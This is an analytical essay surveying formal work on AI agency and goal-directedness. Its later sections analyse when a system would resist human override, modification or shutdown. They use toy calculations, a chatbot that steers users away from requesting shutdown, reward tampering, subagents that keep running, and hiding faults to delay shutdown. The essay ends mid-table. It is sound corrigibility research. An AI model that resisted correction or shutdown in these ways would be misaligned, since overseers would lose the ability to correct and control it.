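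Doubling all the utilities does not affect the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. With a cruder method that fixed β at 1, the doubling would improve predictions for a mouse that always approaches the cheese (an average log probability of −0.018 instead of −0.13). The mouse would therefore seem more strongly directed toward cheese, even though only the units had changed. The maximum score does increase with the number of decisions, since a longer record can contain more evidence of a goal. Ten choices between two options allow a score of up to 6.9.

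MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. If no decision has a causal path to the utility, every policy achieves the same average utility. The most random of these policies is to choose uniformly at random, so the goal predicts the system's decisions no better than chance. A robot that cannot influence its off switch therefore scores zero for being switched off, whatever it does.

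Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, see a problem in cases of this kind. In a grid with no cheese, they point out, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so a definition based on optimal behaviour seems to make every mouse a cheese-seeker. They acknowledge that the score here is zero, but object that zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That seems harmless, since a tie at zero means that no behaviour is evidence of the goal. In another of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. They doubt that the theorem covers this case, because the mouse does make a choice, but the same proof works, since all policies again have the same average utility.

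### What a score for actual behaviour leaves out

The earlier mouse on the icy floor could not see the cheese. Its only optimal policy was to always go right, so it scores 0.69. A clockwork toy that always rolls right has the same policy and the same score. The rock that happens to block a pipe scores ln 10, or 2.3, if we treat its size as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which stops the water.

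The toy would score zero in the example with visible cheese, because the cheese changes sides between trials and the toy would approach it only half the time. Those changes provide the variation that an experimenter would otherwise create by changing a mechanism. Where nothing relevant varies, the score cannot distinguish a goal from a habit that happens to succeed. Tilting the floor and recalculating the score doesn't distinguish them either, because always going right becomes the worst policy, which also scores 0.69. The version of the score with a minus sign would show the change.

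Scoring actual behaviour also makes it hard to tell ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if all of a decision's influence on a goal passes through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the goal. The icy mouse can affect whether it gets cheese only through its position, so it scores at least as high for being on the right as for getting cheese. The cuts in Kenton and colleagues' procedure distinguish ends from means.

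A further weakness is that the score covers only the situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ in a single early move can lead to different parts of the environment and so get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might separate true goals from those that merely fit past behaviour, but leave this to future work.

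In return, MEG does not require specifying which variables are mechanisms. A causal graph of the mouse with visible cheese can include mechanism nodes or omit them. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the graph that includes them, while MEG is the same for both.

A low score can reflect poor ability as well as a weak goal. If the mouse has bad eyesight and can tell where the cheese is only 80% of the time, a score of 0.19 understates its goal-directedness. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares a system's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. On that scale, 0 is random performance and 1 is full goal-directedness, so the short-sighted mouse gets a 1 for making full use of the eyesight it has. The method was designed for tasks such as stacking blocks into towers, where researchers can measure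 the component skills separately.

### Agents relative to a utility and a standard of rationality

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen and colleagues return to mechanisms, but define agency relative to a particular utility function and standard of rationality. A "context" is a setting of all the mechanisms other than the system's own policy. For each context, the standard of rationality lists the policies that a system with that utility function could choose. The system is an agent if its actual policy is on the list in every context.

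Their main standard is best response, which lists only the policies with the highest expected utility. For the icy mouse, a context specifies the ice conditions and where the cheese tends to be, and the list contains whichever direction is better in that context. A mouse that always picks from the list is an agent relative to best response and cheese. The mouse that errs one time in five does not qualify as an agent under best response, but it could under a more lenient standard. Another standard, first-mover rationality, accounts for how other players will react to one's policy. It would suit Ann in the earlier example, who gains by adopting a policy that leads Bob to treat her better.

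A constant utility makes everything an agent under this definition, even the rock. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that describing the rock this way makes no false predictions, but no substantive ones either. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, has the same problem, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does.

The non-triviality condition requires behaviour to differ between at least two contexts. This excludes the rock but still allows a constant utility. Any policy of the earlier click predictor is optimal under that utility, and retraining changes its predictions, so the predictor is a non-trivial agent relative to that utility. The condition shows that a system responds to something, but whoever applies the condition still has to supply a utility that explains the response.

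The other proposals avoid this result. Kenton and colleagues' second condition for a terminal arrow excludes the click predictor. MEG is zero for every system when the utility is constant, for the same reason that it is zero for outcomes the system cannot influence.

Scores can still be trivially high if the goal concerns the system's own actions, because any deterministic policy is perfectly predictable from the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They recommend considering only goals about other variables, such as states of the environment.

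### Does agency depend on who describes the system?

All these proposals require someone to choose the variables or the candidate goals. David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no account of agency can avoid such choices. They call the full set of choices a reference frame. It specifies the boundary between the system and its surroundings, the variables we use to decide whether the system is the source of its actions, and what counts as a meaningful goal or as adaptation.

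A thermostat illustrates the last two, goal-directedness and adaptation. If it breaks and always sets the room to 20°, an observer can still say that its goal is 20°. If it works, it turns on the heat when the room gets cold. This counts as adaptation if any change in output does, but not if the thermostat's rule has to change, as Kenton and colleagues require. Abel and colleagues would say that this requirement is a choice of frame. They would be right, but stating the choice openly removes much of the room for dispute. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a philosophical argument and leaves a formal proof to later work.

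Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the model includes. If a model omits a utility but includes its direct causes, the procedure labels those causes as utilities. If it omits a decision but includes the variables the decision directly affects, the procedure labels those as decisions. Suppose a model of the icy mouse omits the cheese. The mouse still responds when the floor tilts, and its position has no further effects in the model, so being on the right looks like its goal. If the model includes the cheese but omits the mouse's choice, the mouse's position looks like a decision.

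This relativity is limited. The model without the cheese omits a relevant variable, and adding that variable corrects the mistake. Anyone who then makes the cuts will find that the position is only a means, whatever they believed beforehand. Kenton and colleagues also limit the choice of model by requiring that it be clear how to measure and set every variable and its mechanism. The harder cases are those where two models draw the boundary in different places and neither is just a more detailed version of the other.

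Rajcic and Søgaard object that one can always add another detail to a goal, and they see no general way to tell which version a system has. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and it might or might not still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later. They conclude that a score measures the fit between a system and a modelling framework rather than an objective property of the system.

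An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues supports part of this. They simulated a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top edge, a goal in the top right corner and a wind that sometimes blew the agent upwards. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and computed the best policy for each size.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best-fitting goal |
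|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal region grew, the goal-directedness score for the actual reward mostly fell, because a larger goal is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. A neural network also searched for the goal that best fit the agent's behaviour, and the score for that goal stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like the policy of an agent whose goal was only those squares. The agent's behaviour on this grid did not show whether its goal was the larger region or just the near end.

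An experimenter could test this by blocking the nearest squares and letting the agent learn. An agent trained for the larger region would then go to the other squares. Many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse can be tested in the same way, by replacing the cheese or delaying the meal. Experiments can only narrow the range of possible goals, because there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, but narrowing the range is often enough to answer a practical question.

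*The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a cost to goal-directed systems, gives another reply, arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to a stated set of candidate goals. The score is still relative, but people who agree on the candidate goals, the variables and the system's behaviour should also agree on the score. Rajcic and Søgaard do not ask researchers to abandon such measures, but to state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. They suggest watching how behaviour unfolds in simulations under varying constraints, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues do by changing mechanisms.

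Looking inside a system may not reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The networks were tiny and the tasks artificial, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the failure may be partly due to the classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems.

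*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the opposite worry. If a system counts as an individual only because an outside agent draws its boundary, then something must draw that agent's boundary too, and so on without end. The paper therefore looks for the source of action within the system. This regress is a serious problem if drawing the boundary creates the agent, but less of one if the boundary is part of a measurement. Similarly, a train's speed is relative to a frame, such as the ground or another train, but the train moves whether or not anyone chooses a frame.

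### Testing a description

Some descriptions of a system pass tests that others fail. Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction to check a simple description against interventions on the detailed system. To test whether a country can be described as an agent, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility.

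Compared with assuming that nothing would change, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95% under a voting scheme called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, which charges voters in a way that rewards honesty, and by 89% when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, it increased the error by 9%. This may be partly because the network that linked citizens' preferences to countries' utilities was hard to train. Still, the accuracy of describing a country as an agent depended on the voting rule, which the person describing it did not control.

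Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if the mechanisms of the parts never respond to anything, as in a pile of rocks, no grouping of the parts will be a non-trivial agent. The result requires that experimenters can produce every setting in the simple model, and that the simple model preserves every distinction among the direct causes of the grouped variable.

Another approach is to look for conclusions that hold wherever we draw the boundary. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows why this matters in reinforcement learning. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game, and the program behaves the same either way. But the value of each action in a given state, which is central to the theory, can differ between the two descriptions.

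Jiang's simplest example has two equally common situations, with rewards of 1 and 0. Only one action is possible, and the learner predicts 0.5 in both situations. If the boundary hides the difference between them, the prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If the boundary reveals the difference, the prediction is wrong in both situations, and the theorem guarantees only −0.5. The learner's average reward is 0.5 in either case. Jiang then derived a guarantee based only on the learner's predictions on data it would naturally encounter, which is the same for every boundary.

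No one has done the same for agency. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, treat the boundary and the scale and duration of observation as parts of an experiment's specification. They propose that robustness across plausible boundaries could later serve as a criterion for what counts as an individual. They also warn against relying on causal influence alone. In each pair of controllers they built, both exchanged exactly the same information with their surroundings, but one succeeded at its task and the other failed.

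### Which side of the boundary the off switch is on

A description can place an off switch in the system or in its environment, and this choice affects whether the formal tools can reveal resistance to being switched off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning, puts the switch in the environment. A simulated robot must pass through a narrow corridor where people often need to stop it from hitting warehouse workers. The robot can first press a button that disables the interruption, and it may learn to do this if it receives no further reward once stopped. The designers want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

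With this boundary, the causal test can detect the problem. Suppose an experimenter disconnects the button and lets the robot learn again. If the robot used to go to the button and now goes straight to the corridor, its policy depends on the button's mechanism. The robot was resisting, because it pressed the button to make the interruption less likely.

Now suppose someone treats the robot and its stopping mechanism as one machine and records only the moves that machine carries out, not the moves the robot chose. By Kenton and colleagues' rule for omitted decisions, the procedure labels the executed moves as the decisions. The override rule, which determines when and how a person's choice replaces the robot's, is now part of the machine's policy. Changing the override rule therefore means setting part of that policy by hand, and the model has no separate policy that could respond to the change.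 The robot still goes to the button, but no arrow in the diagram shows that it does so because of the override rule.

MEG has a similar problem. If the button is part of the environment, a high score for keeping the interruption disabled is evidence that the robot is trying to do so. If pressing the button is one of the robot's actions, a high score for that action is uninformative, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum possible score for its own actions.

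The mathematics of interaction does not determine where to draw the line between agent and environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that turns a history of signals into actions, and an environment as a rule that turns a history into observations. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. Someone could therefore describe the person at the switch as part of the robot's environment, or the robot as part of the person's.

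The variables a model needs depend on the purpose of the analysis. A customer may reasonably treat the robot and its switch as one product and ask only whether it stops on request. An overseer who wants to know whether the robot resists being stopped needs separate variables for the move it chooses and the move it carries out. Kenton and colleagues make this separation when they model a system that a human can override, and their diagram has an arrow from the mechanism of the executed action to the policy.

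The success rate of attempts to stop the robot is the same whether or not we count the switch as part of the robot. If that rate falls after the robot has trained with a working button, human interference has become less effective, however anyone describes the system. To find out whether the robot's policy is responsible, rather than a worn switch or a slower operator, the overseer still has to treat the switch as separate from the robot and change how it works.

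## What follows when a human blocks, modifies or shuts down the system

Kenton and colleagues discuss one form of human interference, a standing arrangement that lets a person override a system's actions. Their definitions also determine what happens when a person blocks a single action, replaces the policy, changes the objective or makes shutdown unavoidable. Kenton and colleagues do not work out these four cases, so the derivations here, and all the calculations with a human blocker, extend the published work.

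| What the person does | What changes in the causal model | How the policy can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks one action without warning | The value of one variable on one occasion | It cannot |
| Sets up a standing override rule | The mechanism of the executed action | It can yield to the rule or work against it |
| Replaces the policy | The policy itself | It cannot, but an earlier decision might |
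| Changes the objective | The mechanism of the utility | It follows the new objective, but an earlier decision might protect the old one |
| Makes shutdown unavoidable | The link between the system's choices and its utility | It stops responding to its objective |

### One unforeseen block

A single unforeseen block, such as picking up the mouse on the ice on one trial and putting it in the left square, is an object-level intervention and does not change the policy. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, we calculate the effect of such a block by first working out which policies are rational in the original game and then altering the outcome. For a mechanism intervention, we alter the game first and then work out the rational policies.

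The mouse's behaviour may still change, because a policy can already contain instructions for unusual situations. Suppose the mouse can see where it is and gets a second move. After the person puts it down on the left, it may run straight back to the right. It would do the same if it had slipped to the left on the ice, so one incident of this kind is poor evidence that a system has adapted to human interference, let alone that it resists it.

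A system can also adapt to a change that does not last. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* gives the example of a prisoner who hears that he and his partner will both go free if they cooperate. The prisoner adapts to this change, but the person running the game restores the original sentences before the partner chooses. Similarly, an operator who announces a blocker but never installs it can change a system's policy without interfering with its actions.

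### A standing override rule

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proposed a formal model of standing overrides. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment receives whatever action the system chooses. The model adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the system's policy is π. Because this function can depend on the whole policy as well as on the chosen action, it can represent an overseer who inspects a neural network's internal activity and lets the system proceed only if satisfied.

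Their diagram draws the policy as an ordinary decision, with an arrow into it from this function. Kenton and colleagues redrew it because a reader might think that the system sees each override before it acts. In the new version, the chosen action D affects the next state only through the executed action X, which may differ from D because of an override. The system sees the state when it chooses D, but not whether an override is coming. The override rule is the mechanism of X, and it has an arrow to the policy because a system that ignored what it knew about the rule would usually do worse. The terminal arrows into the policy come from the mechanism of the utility, so the override rule matters to the system only as a means to utility.

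The mouse shows what such an arrow can stand for. Suppose that whenever the mouse heads right, a person uses a mechanical arm to move it to the left square with probability h. Heading right without interference is worth 0.70, but a mouse in the left square finds the cheese only one time in ten. Heading right is now worth

(1 − h) × 0.70 + h × 0.10 = 0.70 − 0.60h.

The cheese is usually on the right, so the mouse does best by ending up there as often as possible. Heading right gets it there with probability 0.75 × (1 − h), while heading left gets it there with probability 0.25, by slipping. These probabilities are equal when h is 2/3. Above that, the mouse should head left, which is still worth 0.30.

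Now suppose the mouse can disable the arm by chewing through its cable, at a loss of c. It can then head right without interference, which is worth 0.70 − c. When h is below 2/3, its best alternative is to head right and risk the arm, so it chews the cable if c is less than 0.60h. When h is above 2/3, its best alternative is to turn left, so it chews the cable if c is less than 0.40.

| Chance that the person moves it (h) | Value of heading right | Value of heading left | Best choice if it cannot reach the cable | Most it would pay to disable the arm |
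|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Right | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Right | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Left | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Left | 0.40 |

The last column stops rising at 0.40 because the mouse can always yield and go left, and it will never give up more to escape interference than it would lose by yielding. An overseer can therefore weaken the reason to resist by making the permitted option more attractive. If the cheese were on the right with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, heading right would be worth 0.55 and heading left 0.45, so the mouse would give up at most 0.10 to disable the arm.

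Suppose an experimenter changes the override rule by raising h from 0 to 0.75. A mouse that cannot reach the cable switches from heading right to heading left, while a mouse that can easily chew the cable does so and keeps heading right. Both policies change in response to the rule, so the discovery algorithm draws the same arrow from the override rule to the policy in each case. The arrow shows that the mouse adapts, but not whether it yields to the override or resists it.

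Counting the person's interventions also fails to distinguish the mouse that yielded from the one that chewed the cable, because the arm no longer moves either of them. If both mice headed right, the arm would still move the first three times out of four, but it could not move the second. Resistance reduces a person's ability to intervene, while less frequent intervention may only mean that the system is complying.

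Langlois and Everitt instead distinguish two incentives that a learning algorithm can have. It has an "adversarial state incentive" if it favours policies that lead to situations where overrides have less effect, for example by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch in advance. It has an "adversarial policy incentive" if it favours policies that reduce overrides in the present step. Such a policy might falsely appear easy to interpret, or it might simply prefer actions the overseer does not block, as a mouse that turns left does. The word "adversarial" therefore covers compliance as well as deception, and the distinction doesn't tell us whether the person has lost any control. Some common learning algorithms have neither incentive, because they learn as if nobody ever overrode their actions.

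### A replaced policy

A person can also change the policy directly, for example by overwriting the mouse's policy with "always go left". *Reasoning about Causality in Games* represents this by replacing the relation that determines how an agent chooses its policy. The new relation may depend on different things from the old one, or on nothing. If the person writes in a fixed policy, all the arrows into the policy disappear, so it no longer responds to the ice, the cheese or the override rule. It also cannot respond to its own replacement, because the person has set it.

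When an operator replaces one system's policy, other systems that deal with it may change their behaviour too. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* uses the example of a worker who decides whether to go to university before applying to a firm. A job offer is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 if the worker is hard-working or 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm's best hiring policy normally depends on what workers do. If someone forces the firm to reject every applicant, its policy no longer depends on anything, but the worker now has no reason to pay for university.

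The system could react only through a decision it made before the replacement. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models shutdown as a sequence in which the system makes an early decision, a human decides whether to request shutdown, the system decides whether to obey, and the shutdown either happens or does not. The paper's example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after the person has asked.

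If an engineer replaces the chatbot's later policy with "always stop when asked", the chatbot can no longer open the new window, but it can still steer the conversation because that decision comes before the request. The same is true if the request stops the chatbot directly, as when someone unplugs a robot. Tests that begin with a request cannot detect this earlier influence. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which measures whether AI agents comply with shutdown requests, acknowledges that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown.

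### A changed objective

Suppose a person changes the mechanism of the mouse's utility, so that it gets 1 for missing the cheese and 0 for finding it. Once the mouse has learned this, it goes left, where it misses the cheese 70% of the time, and does not defend its old objective. The labelling step identifies an agent by this kind of change in policy in response to a change in utility. A mouse that kept chasing cheese would not count as an agent with the new utility.

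A system may resist modification because of decisions it makes before the change. Suppose it has ten steps left to run, each worth 1 by its current objective. An engineer plans to modify the objective, which will change the system's behavior so that each step is worth only 0.2 by the old objective. If the system decides beforehand and ranks outcomes by the old objective, the ten steps are worth 10 without the modification and 2 with it. Preventing the modification is then the better option if doing so reduces the total of 10 by less than 8.

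This result depends on how the early decision treats the future. Suppose each step would be worth 1.5 by the new objective.

| How the early decision values the ten steps | Without the modification | With the modification | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the old objective, expecting later behaviour to change | 10 | 2 | Up to 8 to prevent the modification |
| By the old objective, assuming that later behaviour will not change | 10 | 10 | Nothing |
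| By whichever objective is in force at each step | 10 | 15 | Up to 5 to bring the modification about |

A system that evaluates the future as in the last row has no incentive to preserve its present objective, but it may still interfere with the engineer's plans. If it could choose the modification, it would pick whichever objective was easiest to score highly on.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same three ways of planning in a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants the system to gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects this mistake, and the system can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares. An optimal system that maximises whatever reward it will receive sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to 1 and gathers both. A second system judges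 the future by its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A third also uses its current reward function, but plans as if its later actions would keep following that function. It does not avoid the user, and it gets the correction and gathers diamonds.

The system that avoids the user fits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents will protect their reward functions so that their future actions continue to serve those functions. The grid example shows that an agent can have an objective and pursue it well without protecting its reward function, since the system that accepts correction does so. However, that system also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, so the choice between the two designs depends on whether accidental changes are a greater danger than mistakes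 the user cannot correct.

The claim that a system's only incentive regarding its reward function is to preserve it also assumes that the reward function does not directly affect the world, carries no information about what will happen next, and rewards states of the world rather than facts about itself. For example, if other agents can see the reward function, a system might change it to convince them that the system will cooperate.

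### Unavoidable shutdown

Suppose a person removes the mouse from the board after every choice, before it can reach any cheese. Every policy is then worth 0, so a mouse that breaks ties in a fixed order keeps the same policy wherever the experimenter puts the cheese. Removing the mouse has the same effect as the cut in the second condition for a terminal arrow. An experimenter who only tested the mouse with this removal in place would find no arrow from the utility's mechanism to the policy, and therefore no agent.

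*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* proves a more general result. A policy depends on another mechanism because of particular paths through the model. If an intervention cuts at least one necessary arrow in each of these paths, there is no longer a reason for the policy to depend on that mechanism. The cuts can be anywhere along the paths, so a person can make the policy unresponsive to the mechanism without intervening on the policy directly.

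Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* and prove that, under this definition, an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that it believes it cannot influence. A system that knows it cannot avoid shutdown therefore cannot intentionally resist it, but a system that mistakenly believes it can prevent shutdown may still try.

A system may still have choices that matter even when its shutdown looks unavoidable. If the person removes the mouse only after its tenth trial, the mouse has good reason to look for cheese on all ten. Carey and Everitt count a system's shutdown as complete only when any subagents, or other systems it has created, have stopped too. If a subagent keeps running, the original system can still affect its objective through it after being shut down. If a person shuts the system down only after noticing a fault,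 the system may also be able to delay the shutdown by hiding the fault.

In the ten-step example, an avoidable shutdown would reduce the total value from 10 to 0, so preventing it is worthwhile if doing so gives up less than 10 in value. The limit for preventing modification is lower, at 8, because the modified system would still do some good by the old objective. If the modified system would instead work against the old objective, at −0.5 per step, the system would give up as much as 15 in its early decision to prevent the modification, and would prefer shutdown to modification if prevention were impossible.

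A system may therefore have reason to bring about its own shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of ways to halt AI systems, reports theorems in which agents that meet modest-looking conditions often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or sometimes try to get it pressed, even if they must give up something they value to do so. It adds that patience can strengthen the incentive to manipulate the button. In the ten-step example, a system that gives each step half the weight of the previous one values all ten at about 2. It would give up only about 2 to prevent a shutdown, while a fully patient system would give up 10.

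### Response and control incentives

*Agent Incentives* defines two concepts that help distinguish reacting to interference from trying to influence it. Both apply to models with a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

A policy responds to a variable X if setting X to some value would change the decision in at least one situation. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. Suppose the person is at the mechanical arm on half of all trials and, when there, always moves the mouse if it heads right. A mouse that cannot see whether the person is there does best by always heading right, which is worth 0.40. A mouse that can see this does better by going left when the person is present and right when they are absent, which is worth 0.50. All its optimal policies respond to the person's presence, so there is a response incentive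 on that variable.

The influence diagram shows whether a response incentive on X is possible. We remove the arrows into the decision from any observations that cannot help the system, then look for a directed path from X to the decision. Some choice of numbers will create the incentive if and only if there is such a path.

A response incentive can be desirable. *Agent Incentives* notes that designers may want a system to respond to its shutdown button, so that it stops when someone presses it. But the definition does not require the response that the designers want, so a robot that speeds up when someone presses the button also counts as responding.

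The other concept is a control incentive, which *Agent Incentives* calls an instrumental control incentive. It asks whether the system's effect on X, considered separately from all its other effects, makes a difference to its utility. Formally, there is a control incentive on X if every optimal policy satisfies

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

for some possible decision d. Here pa is what the system observes, and U is its utility. U_{X_d} is the utility it would get if X took the value that d would give it, while everything else followed from the decision the system actually makes. A control incentive is possible only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility.

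In the mouse's case, X can be whether the arm works. Suppose h is 0.5 and chewing the cable subtracts 0.35 from the mouse's utility. The mouse can expect 0.40 from heading right, 0.30 from turning left, or 0.35 from chewing the cable and heading right. Its best choice is to head right without chewing the cable. If the arm didn't work for some other reason, heading right would be worth 0.70. There is therefore a control incentive on the arm even though the mouse does not disable it, because the definition includes the benefit of influencing the arm but not the utility lost by chewing the cable.

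Suppose h is 0.75 and chewing the cable reduces the mouse's utility by 0.45. The mouse's best choice is to turn left, which is worth 0.30 whether or not the arm works. The mouse has adapted to the override rule but has no control incentive on the arm. It could also have a control incentive and still not resist. The diagram alone cannot reveal either fact, because the path from the mouse's choice through the arm to the cheese is the same in both examples. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its graphical rules do not measure the strength of an incentive.

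### When adaptation becomes resistance

A system can be an agent in the causal sense without resisting interference. The five cases suggest four further conditions, which together give an optimal system reason to resist.

The system needs foresight to adapt to being blocked, so it may adapt to a standing rule but not to a single block it did not foresee. This foresight does not require conscious planning, since a mouse can learn from repeated trials that the arm is likely to move it. Actual systems may lack foresight, especially when a shutdown happens only once and ends all learning.

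A system also needs some available means of resisting interference. A mouse that cannot reach the cable can only yield or carry on, and a fixed replacement policy cannot undo its own installation. The system may act long before the interference, as when the chatbot steers a conversation to avoid a later request to stop.

The system's decision must depend on outcomes, beyond the interference itself, that the interference would change. This dependence exists if the system foresees a change in its behaviour and judges the future by its old objective, but not if it plans as if the change would never affect its actions. Designers can try to remove the dependence. Carey and Everitt describe methods that give the system a compensating reward when someone tells it to shut down, so that it has no control incentive on the instruction. In the ten-step example, a reward of 10 for shutting down would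 exactly make up for the lost steps.

Finally, resistance has to cost little enough. Suppose interference happens with probability h and costs the system L each time, and yielding to avoid it would cost G. Resistance that fully prevents the interference pays if its cost c satisfies

c < min(hL, G).

For the mouse, L is 0.60 and G is 0.40. When a system cannot avoid interference by yielding, only hL matters. If a modification is sure to happen and would lose the system 8 units, preventing it is therefore worth up to 8 units, or up to 2 if the chance of it happening is one in four. The amount the system gives up to prevent the modification includes any penalty for being caught, so an overseer can affect that amount as well as the stake.

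The main argument against treating these conditions as demanding is that almost any objective gives a system a stake. *The Law of Stop* summarises the common view that continuing to operate is useful for nearly every goal, so capable systems will tend to preserve themselves. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee cannot do so after someone switches it off. This is a good reason to expect the stake to be common, particularly for objectives that extend far into the future. But the argument does not show that a system has a means of resisting, or that resisting would set back its objective less than yielding would. More capable systems may find more means, and ones that set back the objective less, which makes these conditions easier to meet but does not guarantee that they are met.

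### A test for purposeful resistance

A system can make interference less effective by accident. If a mouse chews the cable because it likes the taste, the person loses control of the arm, even though the mouse was not trying to escape that control. The causal definition suggests a way to test whether a system's resistance is intentional. An experimenter makes the interference irrelevant to the system's objective, lets the system learn this, and checks whether the resistance disappears. If it does, the system was resisting for the sake of its objective.

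The experimenter can make the cheese equally likely to be on either side, so that the mouse loses nothing when the arm moves it. A mouse that chewed the cable to get cheese should now stop, since chewing takes effort and no longer helps it get cheese.

This test follows Kenton and colleagues' method for telling ends from means, and their view that only a system that would adapt can be trying to influence something systematically. Ward and colleagues instead define an agent as intending to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Similarly, their coffee-fetching robot resists being switched off so that it can stay on until it has fetched the coffee. If it were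 certain to stay on that long anyway, it could stop resisting.

In the mouse's case, Ward and colleagues' approach amounts to disabling the arm in advance and checking whether the mouse still chews the cable. Combining the two experiments separates three explanations:

| Why the mouse chews the cable | The arm works but cannot affect its chance of cheese | The arm is already out of action |
|---|---|---|
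| To get cheese | Stops | Stops |
| Because it dislikes being moved | Continues | Stops |
| Because it likes the taste | Continues | Continues |

A mouse that dislikes being moved also resists on purpose, but for a different objective from the one the experimenter had in mind. The interference still affects that objective after the cheese has been moved. A negative result from the main test therefore means only that the resistance does not serve the objective the experimenter removed. The system may have another objective, or it may not have learned about the change.

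Ward and colleagues applied their version to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did not head for the end when the coin was in front of it. The two agents would have behaved much the same on levels with the coin at the far right.

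The method requires changing only the outcome in question, which is difficult when the system infers other things from the change. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, the language model GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The added sentence probably drew attention to the danger of the request. A naive reading of the definition, however, implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, because it stopped helping once the user had that knowledge. Telling a system that nobody will shut it down may similarly change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to shutdown.

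A system may also have several reasons for the same action. Ward and colleagues give the example of a donor who wants to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but who would keep the money if donating brought only one of these benefits. Their full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, once guaranteed, would make another action just as good. A test for resistance must also allow for several reasons. A robot might disable its off switch both to finish fetching coffee and to protect a second robot that it operates. If a colleague promises to bring the coffee whenever someone switches the robot off, the robot may still disable the switch to protect the second one.

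## Whether a human overseer is an outside intervention or another agent

An intervention in a causal model comes from outside the model and does not depend on anything in it. The person at the mechanical arm fitted this description because the chance h that they would move the mouse was fixed. Real overseers watch what a system does and may step in more or less often as a result. Their rule for overriding the system is then also a policy, and each policy can depend on the other.

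### When both policies can change

Suppose the person chooses how often to watch. Watching a trial lowers their utility by 0.2, and moving a mouse that is heading right raises it by 1, so they gain from watching if the mouse heads right on more than one trial in five. As before, the mouse does best by heading right when h is below 2/3 and left when h is above 2/3.

If the person always watched, the mouse would always go left and the watching would be wasted. If the person never watched, the mouse would always go right, which would give the person a reason to start. In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, the person watches two trials in three and the mouse goes right on one in five.

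An experimenter now spreads grit on the ice, so that the mouse goes where it chooses with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75.

| Change | How often the person watches | How often the mouse heads right |
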